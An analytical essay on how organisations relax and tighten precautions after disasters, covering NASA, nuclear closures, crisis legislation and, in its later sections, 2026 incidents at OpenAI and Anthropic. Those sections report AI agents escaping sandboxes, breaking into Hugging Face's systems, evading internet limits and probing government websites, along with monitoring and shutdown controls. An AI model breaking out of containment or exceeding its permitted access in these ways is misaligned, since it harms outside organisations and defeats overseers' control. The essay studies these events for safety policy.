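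A study of drug companies found that a serious error pushed them towards safety and away from other goals such as efficiency or innovation. This focus on safety weakened with time, and the activities that replaced it led to further errors. The theory behind the study came from NASA's two shuttle losses, so they can't also confirm it. The evidence for it has to come from the drug companies. The sample covers eight years of drug introductions, which is long enough to show caution weakening after an error but not to show a cycle as long as NASA's. A turn towards safety isn't necessarily overcorrection, since the companies may have been doing too little before.

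Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* turns this account into a computer simulation. In the model, attention to safety rises only when a serious error occurs. At all other times it shrinks by a constant fraction, and the organisation's knowledge about safety gradually declines too. As knowledge falls, errors become more likely. The model can't show that real organisations forget, because it assumes forgetting, but it does illustrate a trap in which organisations that put more emphasis on safety have fewer errors and therefore fewer failures to learn from.

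### How protection turns into output

Everyone can see a launch or a delay, but when an inspector finds a crack, nobody can be sure that it would have caused an accident. Managers who compare the cost of inspections with their results therefore see a definite expense and an uncertain benefit. NASA (2013) described the consequences in its own magazine. Extra checks and reviews made its early rockets more dependable but also more expensive, and engineers and managers eventually cut back on them to save money.

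NASA's 1996 contract with its Shuttle operator had the same imbalance, even though NASA had tried to put safety first. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fees, but it also kept 35% of whatever it saved. Savings appeared in the accounts every year, while a small increase in the chance of losing a shuttle might not have shown up for decades.

Staff departures made the loss harder to notice. NASA cut its workforce through buyouts and early retirement, and a hiring freeze kept out most of the younger people who could have learned from those leaving. By 2000, some important technical areas depended on a single expert. The savings went into things people could see, including $190 million that NASA moved from the Shuttle to the space station in 1997 alone.

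This can happen without anyone misjudging the odds of an accident. An AI company could become less safe in the same way if each year it moved a few people from safety testing to its next model, and each move seemed reasonable.

### When trimming is justified

An organisation that never relaxed a precaution would waste a lot of money, and a good safety record is a legitimate reason to relax some of them. After Challenger, the Shuttle's loss rate was one in 25 flights, or 4%. It then flew 87 missions safely, so just before Columbia's last flight the rate was one in 112, or 0.9%. Someone with no other information would have been right to lower their estimate of the risk by more than three-quarters. The loss of Columbia raised the rate to 1.8%, within the range the Office of Technology Assessment had reported in 1989. If the true risk was 2% per flight throughout, NASA still had about a 17% chance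 of completing those 87 flights without a loss.

The staff and inspections NASA was removing had helped produce its good safety record. The early flights were evidence about a programme with around 30,000 people, and weaker evidence about one with 18,000. Under the rule of three, even 30 safe flights with the smaller workforce would have been compatible with losing a shuttle on one flight in ten.

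Whether it makes sense to cut a safeguard depends on how much it lowers the risk. A White House advisory committee put the cost of recovering from Challenger at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. At that figure, leaving aside the lives at stake, a check that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $120 million per flight, and one that lowers it by a thousandth of a point is worth $120,000. NASA would have been right to drop the second if it cost millions. But engineers can't tell the two apart from a few dozen successful flights, so they have to test the parts and find out how much margin remains. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of doing that work.

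### Organisations that stayed careful

Commercial aviation is the best-known example of an industry that became safer without needing frequent disasters to prompt improvements. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. The regulator holds competing airlines to the same minimum safety rules, so none can drop a rule to save money, and a separate agency investigates accidents. Airlines also fly so often that small faults turn up constantly, which lets engineers measure many dangers before they kill anyone. The Space Shuttle flew only 113 times in its first 22 years, which gave engineers far fewer chances to find faults this way.

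Aviation became safer partly because aircraft and navigation improved, not only because institutions remembered past accidents. They also did not always act on the plentiful data they had. The quiet period ended when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there thousands of times in the few years before the collision.

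The US Navy may be a better comparison for organisations that run a small number of very dangerous systems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the Navy's nuclear ships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of at most about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy's reactor programme had stayed careful without a reactor accident of its own to learn from. It studied other organisations' accidents, and between 1996 and 2003 it taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the loss of Challenger. NASA did not train new engineers in this way on any of its own accidents.

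The Navy also has a programme called SUBSAFE, which certifies that submarines are fit to dive. It began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 and was still working 40 years later. In both programmes, the people who set technical requirements and decide on exceptions are separate from the managers responsible for costs and schedules. SUBSAFE is also relatively immune to budget pressure.

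The Air Force had a similar arrangement for its unmanned rockets. The Aerospace Corporation, an independent non-profit, checked each one before launch. Of these rockets, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial rockets. Differences between the rockets may explain some of that gap.

The Board wanted NASA to adopt the same separation. Graham Warwick reported in Flightglobal that the Board had no confidence that NASA could fly the Shuttle safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. But the Board chose its examples because they were successful, and did not look for organisations that had independent safety authorities and suffered disasters anyway. The Navy and the Air Force show that caution can last for decades, but they are weaker evidence of which habits made it last.

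## Government reactions to disasters and what they cost

NASA began cutting the Shuttle's budget in 1991 partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the loss of Challenger. To show that a reaction went too far, researchers have to compare its cost with the harm that people could reasonably have expected it to prevent at the time. They have measured the cost of a few famous reactions, including those to the attacks of September 2001 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, but the harm prevented is much harder to estimate.

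### A test for overcorrection

A precaution is worth its cost if

cost < (reduction in the probability of a disaster) × (harm the disaster would do)

Suppose a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage seems to have a 2% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth up to $100 million a year. If the disaster then happens, the evidence justifies raising the estimate to 4%, and the safeguard would still halve the chance, it is worth up to $200 million a year. A government that now pays $150 million a year for it is reacting sensibly, but one that pays $400 million is overcorrecting.

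A sudden change after a disaster does not by itself show overcorrection. If the safeguard costs $80 million, it was worth buying even before the disaster, and a government that buys it only afterwards is correcting earlier neglect. An AI company that goes from almost no monitoring before an incident to a great deal a month later may be doing the same.

If the chance of a disaster is 4% a year, a decade without one is likely even if nobody takes precautions, so it can't show that precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

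A government's reaction to a disaster usually includes several measures. Each measure needs its own test, as each of NASA's inspections did, because a package can pass as a whole even when one of its measures is a waste.

### Road deaths after September 2001

The best-known estimate concerns the public's reaction to the hijackings of September 11, 2001. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimated how many Americans died on the roads because they were afraid to fly after the attacks. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Before the attacks, miles driven were growing by 0.9% a year. Growth rose to around 3% for the next twelve months, then dropped back to 0.5%. The increase was sharpest on rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving.

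Gigerenzer calculated the expected number of fatal crashes for each month by taking the average for 1996 to 2000 and adding nine, because 2001 had been running slightly above that average. The actual number was higher than expected in all twelve months after the September 11 attacks. The excess came to 1,505 crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

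The estimate of extra road deaths depends heavily on how many deaths are assumed to have occurred without the attacks. Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 extra deaths for October to December 2001. In *Consequences for Road Traffic Fatalities of the Reduction in Flying Following September 11, 2001*, Sivak and Flannagan instead assumed that the change in road deaths from the first eight months of 2000 to the first eight months of 2001 would have continued, and estimated 1,018 extra deaths for the same three months.

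*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to an earlier version of the estimate, raises the question of whether it commits the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. National totals can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a non-experimental study can't rule out every other explanation. For example, if slower airport security also led people to drive, some of the deaths would be due to the government's precautions rather than to fear.

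Fear of an attack doesn't always have this effect, because the harm from avoiding a danger depends a great deal on what people do instead. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes both fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that after the London bombings of 2005, people used the Underground less and bicycle accidents rose.

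Whether people overcorrected by avoiding planes depends on how many further attacks they had reason to expect. The comparison with the 256 passengers doesn't show overcorrection, because staying off planes in October could not save anyone who had died in September. Suppose one in six would-be passengers stayed away for the whole year. To save as many of them as the 1,595 people Gigerenzer estimates died on the roads, the attacks they avoided would have had to kill about 9,600 passengers if everyone had flown. At 64 passengers a plane, the average on September 11, that is about 150 hijacked planes in a year. Even if the true number of road deaths was only half Gigerenzer's estimate, that is still about 75 planes. People had good reason to expect more attacks in late 2001, but not on that scale, so this looks like an overcorrection.

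### Reactors closed after Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Power companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people used less energy as a result, and more of them died during very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself.

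That conclusion holds only if prices affected energy use and energy use affected deaths in the cold. It also depends on the number of deaths attributed to the accident, which changes a lot if it includes people who died because of the evacuation. The abstract of a later version keeps the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

The shutdown should be judged by the future accidents it might have prevented, rather than against the Fukushima accident, which it could not undo. If the estimate is right, the shutdown would have had to avert at least one more accident as deadly as Fukushima to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That is a demanding standard, but right after the accident nobody knew whether other plants had the same weaknesses, and stopping them to find out was easier to justify. The case for keeping a reactor closed gets weaker once inspectors have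 checked it.

Germany's government had intended to keep the country's 17 reactors open, but after Fukushima it decided to close them all by 2022, and it shut about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicts each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and the limits of the grid. They then used the model to estimate what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept operating.

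Coal plants and imports replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear power, and electricity prices rose. Deschenes, in *Out of phase*, estimates the health costs of the switch at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution increased the risk of death. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, an earlier version of the study estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year.

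Germany had planned to replace its reactors with renewable energy, and output from renewables grew by more than enough to do so. But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal and gas instead. This assumes that Germany would have built nearly as much renewable energy without the phase-out. Deschenes writes that the result holds even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that the study's question was too narrow, because everyone already knew that coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power. Delucchi thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term.

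The study measures the cost of the closures much better than the benefit, which Deschenes says is hard to quantify. For a rough estimate, suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. The closures would then have to prevent one such accident every 60 to 170 years to justify their cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 900 years. On these figures, the closures cost at least five times as much as they could be expected to save. The conclusion would change if an accident cost several trillion euros, or if the German reactors were much more dangerous than average.

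Fukushima doubled the number of accidents in that record, so it justified some increase in concern. But Germany had reasons besides fear of another accident to close its reactors. Opposition to nuclear power had been strong since the 1970s, and in a 2015 survey 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Some of them would have accepted serious drawbacks to get rid of nuclear waste, or of a risk they disliked more than pollution. The accident may have let the government do what many voters had wanted for decades.

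### Laws passed in a crisis

Legal scholars disagree about whether the laws that follow financial crises are overcorrections. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a prominent group who think voters' temporary outrage pushes lawmakers into hasty "bubble laws". Roberta Romano of Yale Law School is the best-known member of this group, and John Coffee of Columbia Law School is one of its main critics.

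Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that in a crisis, the public and the media demand action before anyone understands what went wrong. Legislators who want to be re-elected have to do something, so Congress adopts proposals that people were already promoting for other reasons. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, required auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls. Congress took the idea from a 1991 banking law, and Romano says nobody analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size.

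After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which is 848 pages long and required regulators to write 400 rules. Regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary. Romano argues that Congress delegates so much because it can then take credit if the rules work and blame the regulators if they don't.

Mistakes in crisis laws may matter more because the American system makes laws hard to repeal. Romano wants these laws to expire unless Congress renews them. With only an expiry date, Congress could renew a law without scrutiny, so the law should also include criteria for judging its success, set up a panel of independent experts and guarantee a vote on their recommendation. In another version of the plan, each regulation would expire after five years unless a review found that its benefits justified its costs. Several US states abandoned similar reviews after the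 1970s because their legislators lacked the time, so Romano gives most of the work to the experts.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that strong financial laws tend to follow crashes, but thinks they could hardly pass at any other time. Banks are few, rich and well organised, while the people a banking crisis would hurt are numerous and scattered, so in normal times the banks usually win. A crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome them for a while, but then attention moves on and the banks get the rules weakened. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If he is right, putting an expiry date on a law would give the banks a second chance to defeat it after the public had stopped paying attention.

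*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) gives examples of the decline. Dodd-Frank required regulators to limit pay schemes that reward bankers for taking risks, but they never adopted the rules. Congress also raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high, so the reaction and the retreat may both have gone too far.

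Coffee's account leads to the same cycle as disaster myopia even if the banks forget nothing, because they may understand the danger and still lobby against the rules. Europe went through the same crisis but had not reversed its reforms by 2018. If fading memory were enough to undo rules, Europe's should have weakened too. Coffee attributes the difference to European politics, in which no single party or election can change the direction of policy. But he also says that Europe arguably did less to begin with, which would have left its banks with less to fight.

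In reply, Romano points out that investors have organised allies, including unions and public pension funds, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also argues that both of Coffee's complaints support expiry dates, because a public review in Congress would make it harder for banks to weaken rules by quietly lobbying regulators, and would get regulators to fix bad rules sooner. Coffee treats the internal controls rule as a mistake that officials soon corrected, but Romano notes that it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt even the smallest companies.

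Neither Romano nor Coffee shows whether a crisis law cost more than the harm it could have prevented. Romano notes that banks were spending billions of dollars to comply with Dodd-Frank, but another crisis like 2008 would be so expensive that making one even slightly less likely could justify the spending. There is better evidence that some crisis measures addressed the wrong problem. The public hated the bailouts of 2008, and Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's power to rescue a major bank. Coffee thinks a rescue may be the soundest way to stop one bank's failure from spreading. If so, the restriction could make the next crisis worse, whatever it costs to implement.

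### Disasters that change little

These cases attract attention because governments or the public reacted strongly, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens after a disaster. In *Policy Shock* (2017), Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener compared responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and found that they varied widely. Fukushima, for example, led Japan to stop its reactors and Germany to close its own for good, but fast-growing Asian economies still had dozens under construction several years later.

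After a disaster, people sometimes become more worried but policy hardly changes. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, offer an explanation based on diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people overreact to surprising news. In their model, a storm or flood makes voters overestimate the chance of another, so they want the government to do more to limit climate change. But the disaster also destroys part of the country's output, and the government has to spend money and effort on rebuilding. If the lost output and rebuilding affect policy more than the voters' demands do, the government does less to prevent future disasters even though voters are more afraid.

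In this model, a worse disaster doesn't necessarily produce more prevention, because it leaves fewer resources and additional fear has less and less effect. Prevention appeals to voters partly because it makes the future more certain, and a small cut in a probability that already seems high does little to reduce the uncertainty. The shortage can also last longer than the fear, so prevention may remain low after voters have calmed down.

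Galanis and colleagues illustrate the idea with eight major storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters than usual that year. Over the following decade, they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than twelve other Western European countries. Public concern about global warming tended to rise most in countries where the storms did the most economic damage.

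Because they have data on only 16 countries, Galanis and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test. Counting laws also doesn't measure how strong they are. Finland, for instance, introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990. A small country can do little to prevent its own storms by cutting emissions, so its voters might reasonably have preferred better flood defences.

Galanis and colleagues also review other research with similar findings. Otto and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries and found that frequent or severe disasters were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. Wappenhans and colleagues (2024) found that mainstream European parties did not pay more attention to the environment after extreme weather, although Green parties did for a short time.

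An AI accident might leave little to rebuild, in which case a lack of time and expertise could be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. The engineers and officials who understand the failure would be busy containing it and answering questions about it, and they may also be the people needed to write better long-term rules. Work on those rules could stop even as polls showed a sharp rise in fear.

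## What AI companies did before and after their incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their precautions several times in 2025 and 2026 and published dated accounts of what they knew. For each change, readers can check whether the company had revised its estimate of the danger, its precautions or both. Fading memory could explain a change, but so could competition, publicity or new evidence.

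### Warnings before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

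| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent with internet access it should not have had | Did not stop the activity |
| June 27 | An automated alert about related activity | Investigated, and let the test continue |
| July 5 | An internal service that had failed the day before, under heavy use by agents | Closed the security weaknesses they found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
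| July 11 | Nothing (the agents broke into Hugging Face) | Nothing |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Told the public |

OpenAI concluded that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Guttentag and Herring listed a slow reaction to bad news among the symptoms of disaster myopia, but part of this delay arose simply because the leaders who handled the July 5 failure did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. They treated the failure as a security incident and closed the weaknesses they found, and testing resumed. An organisation can be slow in this way even if everyone in it has an accurate idea of the danger.

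That doesn't explain June 27, when staff looked into an alert and decided to continue the test. How bad a decision this was depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Even if only one in a hundred led to a serious breach, stopping the test would be worthwhile if a breach did more than a hundred times as much harm as the delay. A break-in at another company does far more harm than delaying one test by a few days, so stopping was probably the right choice even at those odds.

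OpenAI's choice of what to monitor gives a better idea of where it expected trouble. Before July, it ran automated monitors on many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor the tests that led to the break-in this way. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

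The models in those tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI had left some of these off deliberately, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. That is a good reason to switch off refusals, but not to go without a monitor, which can watch a model without restricting it. OpenAI seems to have thought an accident during testing too unlikely to need a monitor, which would fit the threshold heuristic. The expense of monitoring may also have contributed.

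OpenAI handled another warning much better. On July 20, it reported that a model designed to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited use by staff. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It found the problem early because it had been watching that model closely from the start. But this experience did not lead OpenAI to monitor the hacking tests.

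### The August pause

After the discovery, OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that strict new controls were slowing its research.

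On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI suspended any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

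On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused any AI development over safety before, and that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

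That description fits some of the measures better than others. OpenAI first stopped work in July, before it had the Astra results, so those results can't explain the first halts. OpenAI would probably have added the extra controls on Astra anyway, because the framework, first published in 2023, required them. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems, which gives the break-in a larger role than the company's remark to reporters did.

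OpenAI had raised both its precautions and its estimate of the danger. Axios reported that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which was written when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued aims their developers had not intended.

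Publicity probably influenced how much OpenAI disclosed. Hugging Face revealed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. A public pause could also improve OpenAI's reputation, and OpenAI presented this one as evidence that it was "pacing" its development. But the company also rebuilt research systems that its customers never see, which is harder to attribute to publicity, and competition would have been a reason not to pause.

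OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from tests that OpenAI based on the July accident and ran without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the break-in, went after off-limits targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

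OpenAI's caution therefore did not simply fade with time. It had new evidence when it relaxed, but that evidence was limited. By the rule of three, a model that made no such attempt in 100 independent tests could still make one up to 3% of the time. Tests modelled on the last accident also reveal little about other kinds of failure, and OpenAI warned that future incidents might not resemble this one.

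### The second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's timings. A monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Detection was faster than in July, when the alert that exposed the break-in at Hugging Face came eight days after it. But OpenAI still needed about two and a half hours to stop the agent's work. The company says it then kept the training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until October 1, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

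Beijing Business Today, a Chinese newspaper, reported that OpenAI considered this event less serious than the earlier ones. Yet the company paused both training and evaluation. The two-week pause it announced in August had covered only reinforcement learning. It also abandoned the training run involved, even though its scoring system already penalised such escapes.

This smaller event could justify a stronger reaction, even if that looks like an overcorrection, because it was evidence about whether the new defences worked. Suppose that after August, OpenAI thought there was a 90% chance that its rebuilt containment was sound, which would make a leak in the first month 2% likely, and a 10% chance that it had a serious flaw, which would make a leak 50% likely. After one leak, however harmless, OpenAI should raise its estimate of the chance of a serious flaw to about 74%. Stopping to look for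 the flaw would then be reasonable.

The leak also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had done too much in August. The new isolation failed to prevent the problem, though the new monitoring caught it quickly. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, strongly criticised the company's handling of the break-in but thought its first pause was sensible whatever the motive. This evidence doesn't show whether either pause prevented enough harm to justify the lost research.

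How much publicity influenced OpenAI's pause in September depends on the order of events. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed a review of several incidents over the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the company decided to halt development only hours later. OpenAI later reported that the pause had begun on September 20. If that date is right, embarrassment over the websites might explain when the company announced the pause, but not why it stopped. OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI advanced.

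### The rules in place by November

On November 18, OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models continually look for ways out. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts the security team.

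OpenAI also built a central control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of someone ordering it to stop, even if researchers haven't put a stop function in their own programs. The output also stops if the control system fails. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, so the automatic stop may matter more than the faster shutdown.

A model must now pass a safety review before staff can use it outside the isolated environment, and another before its public release. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If people disagree about disclosure, the company's internal safety advisory group decides.

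OpenAI gave reasons for the stricter rules besides the accidents. Models in research have not yet had all their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Some research also uses far more agents than a customer would. OpenAI gave the example of a team of 10,000 agents that it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. More agents mean more chances for something to go wrong, so OpenAI needed better protection even if its estimate of the risk per agent had not changed.

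It is less clear how much of its computing power OpenAI moved to safety. The company said that it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, and that it was using significantly more computing power for monitoring. It estimated that monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so monitoring's share of the company's total depends on how much activity it covers. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's computing power, for example, monitoring would use another 6%. The estimate excludes safety research and does not show how much computing power the company used for safety before July.

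*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that by December, OpenAI was openly describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage and arguing that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. It wanted all developers to accept common limits and to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This proposal could help OpenAI as well as the public, since it would slow OpenAI's rivals too. The argument also implies that competition could weaken a company's precautions even if nobody there forgot the summer of 2026.

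### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had already acted on a similar argument. Earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, before any of the break-ins, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, explains that the new policy put less weight on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic also began to publish regular risk reports on all its models.

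Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced, and the world could become less safe. It also thought the science of testing models had not produced the clear dividing lines its old policy needed.

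Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. This resembles the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken described at NASA.

Competition is a better explanation than disaster myopia for Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, and it is the one Anthropic gave. Anthropic was not reporting a lower risk, and two months later it rated its newest model as riskier than its earlier ones. A promise to pause also requires nothing of a company until the conditions for pausing arrive, so dropping it did not immediately remove any protection from a model.

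The policy was first tested that summer, when Anthropic argued that it had no need to copy OpenAI's August pause. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding, given its own security incidents and its earlier calls for a pause. On September 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its advanced training too. Anthropic therefore paused without a binding commitment, but nobody knows whether it would have paused sooner or for longer under the old policy.

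### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic rates several kinds of risk separately. The ratings below are for alignment risk, the danger that a model itself takes harmful actions its developers did not intend. They come from the company's risk reports and from its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Rating | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Better monitoring, but errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security |
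| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low | A summary first gave "low" by mistake, corrected on June 25 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Compared with Fable 5's "very low" | No new worrying behaviour, and no more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| August 14 | Models covered by the second risk report | Low | Recent incidents in tests of hacking ability |
| After the August report | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low | The same incidents |

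In April, Anthropic did not think the errors it had found posed significant risks with a model of that ability, but it warned that the same standard of work would be inadequate for stronger models. It had revised its estimate upwards without a public accident, which is more consistent with learning from evidence than with a cycle of forgetting and panic.

The one clear change of label came in August, and Anthropic attributed it to greater uncertainty after the disclosures of incidents in hacking tests. Some of those incidents were Anthropic's own. Beijing Business Today reported that over the summer the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment and reached real systems. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds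 that Meta disclosed a similar problem with its models.

Anthropic had a clean record before the review partly because it had looked so little. The review found three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may have given a model no opportunity to get out. Anthropic had good reason to raise its estimate, but the public evidence doesn't show whether one step up its scale was the right amount.

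Anthropic also changed its precautions, pausing some training and reassigning about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, but that it was not slowing its development generally.

The August report also changed a rating unrelated to escaping agents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, after discovering that one of its automatic filters had left a gap for eleven months. The risk had been higher than the company thought throughout that time, though no accident had drawn attention to it. The new rating corrected an earlier underestimate,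 even though it would look like a sudden rise in fear on a chart. Anthropic also became less confident in its "low" rating for automated AI research, because its models had become too good for the tests it was using.

The labels "low" and "very low" are too coarse to measure how far an estimate moved, because they have no published probabilities attached and either could cover a wide range. Anyone who read the uncorrected June summary would have recorded a rise in risk in early June and a fall on June 25, although Anthropic (2026) had fixed only a wording error and its assessment had not changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, still used the June rating as its reference point. The August report came only three weeks after that, so the change could reflect the time needed for a review rather than a sudden loss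 of confidence.

### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI had tightened and then relaxed other safeguards a year earlier. During 2025, reports grew of people who had become delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT. In early August, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take breaks. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. In September, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason more carefully before they answer.

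On October 14, seven weeks after the lawsuit, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He said the company now had better tools and had mitigated the serious mental-health issues, so it would safely relax the restrictions "in most cases". He added that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December.

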